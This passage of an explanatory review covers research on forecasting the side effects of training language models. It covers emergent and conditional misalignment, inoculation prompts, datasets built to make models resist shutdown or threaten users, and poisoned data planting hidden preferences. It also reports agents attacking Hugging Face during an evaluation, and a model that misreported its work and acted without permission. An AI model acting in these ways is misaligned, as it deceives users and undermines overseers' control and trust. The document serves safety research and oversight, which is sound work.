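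*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. PPO and GRPO limit changes in an action's probability, and the paper argues that with random rewards, updates under this limit mostly change how varied the model's answers are. The paper also reports that none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is useful evidence against contamination in its experiments, but it can rule out only the listed sources.

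Both explanations attribute the effect to the base model. A forecaster can measure how varied the model's answers are by sampling from it, but finding out what it has memorised may require the original training text, which outsiders usually can't see. A training run with random rewards is a good control. If scores rise as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the correct rewards probably didn't teach the model much.

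### Narrow training with broad effects

A model's associations can also spread the effect of training to behaviour that was not part of the training. The best-studied examples come from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model doesn't try anything out or receive a reward, but the forecaster faces the same question of how a narrow change will generalise.

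*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. A model trained on secure code for the same tasks did not behave this way. The same was true in their tests of a model trained on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

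One interpretation is that the training makes the model imitate a different character. Suppose a careful assistant would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, and the base model initially gives the malicious character a probability of 0.1%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so three answers raise them from 1 in 999 to about 125 to 1. If a teacher has asked for the code, both characters would write it, so the odds stay the same. This calculation reproduces the different effects of the two datasets, though networks don't literally perform it.

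It also suggests remedies, such as diluting the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested several and found that the remedies often hid the problem instead of removing it. The models behaved well on ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, but misbehaved when a question contained a cue from the training data. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
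|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | The question mentions fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Answer formatted as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | The same | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | The same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
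| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | The question is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row does not fit the simple calculation, which predicts no change when users request the code. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. The fourth row is more encouraging, because later training on harmless chats removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, even with the cue.

### How the training prompt changes the result

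Developers can also add an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that makes the bad behaviour in the examples look acceptable or expected. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used this when training its production models with reinforcement learning. According to the character interpretation, training should change the model's general character less if the instruction already explains the behaviour.

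The researchers tried inoculation on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. Models trained on this data without inoculation said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the models were tested without an instruction, four never claimed to be Hitler, three did so at most 1% of the time, and inoculation failed in one.

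When the test included the inoculation prompt, the nine other models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also produced the claim at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others, although the models differed only in their random seed. A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, worked much better, and the claim returned only with instructions very similar to it. A developer who knew the method and the dataset but had not tried the exact wording could not have predicted which result it would give.

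One experiment came closer to reinforcement learning by training a model on its own answers, as PPO and GRPO do. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for such answers. One version trained on answers GPT-4.1 had written itself, and another on answers from a different model. When the test included the inoculation prompt, the first version gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. Training on its own answers also removed the misbehaviour when the test instead used a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. The researchers found a similar benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

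These were supervised runs, and there is less evidence from reinforcement learning itself. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that earlier safety training reduced the harmful behaviour that reinforcement learning produced in some environments and increased it in others, depending on their design.

Good behaviour can spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations to its usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the task). Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health. A forecaster who assumed that rewarding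 a trait in one field would improve it in others would have done well here. However, the benchmarks measure the traits OpenAI hoped to improve and may not reveal other side effects.

### Forecasts from reading the data

To test forecasting methods properly, researchers need many training sets with known side effects, and until recently they had only a few dozen. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search that produced 6,575 more. The search looks for sets of about 150 questions and answers that resemble ordinary training data but make a model trained on them show one of eight chosen behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. It fine-tunes a small model on each candidate set and measures how often the behaviour appears.

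The researchers then asked machine-learning researchers to read a sample of 64 datasets and guess which of the eight behaviours each would produce. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 guesses from 21 people. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, made forecasts for the same datasets. Many datasets turned out to produce several behaviours, so there are two ways to score a guess:

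| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the dataset produced | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | About 67% | 12.5% |

The last row is not in the study but follows from its figures, since 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often. By the first measure, a forecaster who always answered "resisting shutdown" without reading any data would have done about as well as the experts. That answer also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually gave it when it missed the intended behaviour and got most of its remaining correct answers that way. In the second column, which is more informative, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than both the experts and chance.

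The search deliberately favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so these scores don't indicate how predictable ordinary training data is. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the same data again. All the training was supervised. Forecasting would be harder for reinforcement learning, because the answers the model will train on don't exist yet.

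Still, most of the side effects also appeared in other models. When the researchers trained five others from the Qwen and Llama families, 72% of the datasets produced the intended behaviour in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect the automatic forecasters had predicted and 53% for those whose effect they had all missed. So the effects that are hardest to forecast are also the least consistent across models, which limits the harm from missing them.

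The problem has already affected a released product. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest, and that it used the finding to improve the training of the model's successor.

### Forecasts from inside the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict side effects from the untrained model's internal activity. Their method has three steps:

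1. Run the model on each training example, record its activity at the last word in every layer, and average over the examples.
2. Ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activity, multiplied by a constant α.
3. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears, and use this rate as the forecast.

The idea is that training on the data would push the network's activity in roughly the direction of the average. On Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for the training.

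The researchers tested it on datasets that looked harmless but were built to give a model a hidden preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

| Item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

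The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues compared their method with a keyword search, a language model's judgement of the text, and random changes to the network's activity, none of which detected the preferences. A simpler baseline, forecasting that training will change nothing, would have been wrong by 46 percentage points on average, compared with 41 for the method.

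They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on ordinary instructions or on code. The average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. The forecasts may look more accurate than they are, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the actual outcome, they chose α using the outcome they were trying to predict.

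Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly argues that emergent misalignment is predictable from how the base model represents the training data and the test questions. But when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random words to it, neither of the two predictors they tried could forecast how the answers would change. A forecast like this may therefore fail when users word the questions differently.

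### Forecasts from small runs and early signs

Scaling laws are based on small runs, so it is natural to use small runs to predict behaviour too. *TuneAhead* (2026) combines statistics about a dataset with signals from a short trial run to predict how well a fine-tuned model will perform. The paper warns that the method does not assess safety and should not be used as a safety filter.

Behaviour may be harder to extrapolate than performance. In the mixtures of insecure code and chat, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code. But on some individual questions, including one in which the user offers the model a wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check that this was not noise. A developer who extrapolated from small shares would have wrongly predicted that the rate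 on the wish question would keep rising.

Another approach is to give a language model the first part of a training curve and ask it to predict the rest. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), more information sometimes made such forecasts worse. On one group of fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5's skill score fell from 0.565 to 0.007 when the prompt included full details of the setup. The details showed that the runs would repeat their data several times. Claude Opus 5 relied on the familiar pattern that repetition leads to memorisation, but the effect was much weaker than it expected, and it typically predicted 2.7 times the actual fall in training error. The same details slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts. All these forecasts predict error on text, not behaviour.

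Some signs of what a model will learn appear only after training starts. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of change in a model's weights shifted much more in runs where the model learned to exploit the reward than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the exploitation. The shift could serve as a warning, but detecting it requires a clean run for comparison.

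Correct forecasts are also hard to define. Most studies of emergent misalignment report one overall rate of bad answers, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. The rate also varies with the judge and the choice of questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, until its researchers noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length. After they removed that difference, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. A forecast of the instant cure would have matched the original result only because of the difference in length.

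### Familiar patterns and a hidden starting point

Pretraining arguably makes agents more predictable. A language model that goes wrong mostly does so in ways that people have written about, such as lying or playing a villain, so a forecaster can describe the likely side effects in ordinary words. An Amidar agent that stands still because one line is already filled in, by contrast, is doing something no player would think of. GPT-5.6 Sol's success at naming side effects from the data supports this view. So does the transfer of side effects between models, since different models are pretrained on much of the same text. Latent policy gradients, by comparison, needed hundreds of trained agents to cover a single kind of maze.

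The case against such forecasts is that they rely on associations nobody can inspect. Researchers still disagree about whether Qwen2.5-Math had memorised its test problems, even though this is a simple factual question about one model. They can question a base model only with the prompts they think of, and ordinary prompts don't reveal conditional misalignment. Few people would guess that telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could lead it to take on Hitler's persona.

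Pretraining seems to help more with predicting what might go wrong than with predicting how often it will happen or what will trigger it. Someone who read the 90 biographical answers could probably have named Hitler as the risk, but could not have said whether a given seed would show the persona in 0% or 90% of its answers to one harmless prompt. Developers also need to know the rate and the trigger, because a fault that appears in one of a million conversations requires a different response than a fault that appears in one of ten.

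Selection arguments have the same gap, because in a language model the starting shares of the possible goals come from pretraining.

### How developers decide whether to continue a run

In practice, developers mostly test behaviour during and after training and try to contain the model in the meantime. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would first assess the model's behaviour through smaller-scale training and evaluations. This is a forecast from pilot runs, but the announcement gives no predicted rates to check later.

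A month later, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about the internal tests with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The post mentions no forecast from before the tests, so it is unclear whether anyone had expected either problem. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests that it attributes the faults to this particular training, not the base model.

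On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are organised, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and admits that such rigour is difficult for AI.

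The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main technical points:

- The developer checks the training data with AI agents and by hand, and adjusts the graders to penalise reward hacking instead of rewarding it.
- It tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets thresholds that block the run.
- Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.
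- Versions of the model from the run itself attack the sandbox, the closed system that contains them, to find gaps.
- Live monitoring detects misaligned actions and can pause the run.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, covers the organisational side. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The people in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. The developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade other models.

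Several of these measures act on causes a forecaster would examine. Repairing the graders changes which behaviours earn reward, and reviewing the data may reveal side effects, though the experts' score of 21% gives reason to doubt that manual review can find many of them. But neither outlet mentions a requirement to make numerical predictions of the model's behaviour before the run and compare them with the results. Adding one would take little extra work and would produce a record of how accurate such forecasts are.

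By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain how the model will behave at that stage. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access.

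That month OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months on this and related claims, with access to training data and to models saved at different points in training. To judge incentives, the team will have to work out which behaviours the rewards favoured, as in a selection argument. Because OpenAI's models have already been trained, the team can check its reasoning against their behaviour. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details.
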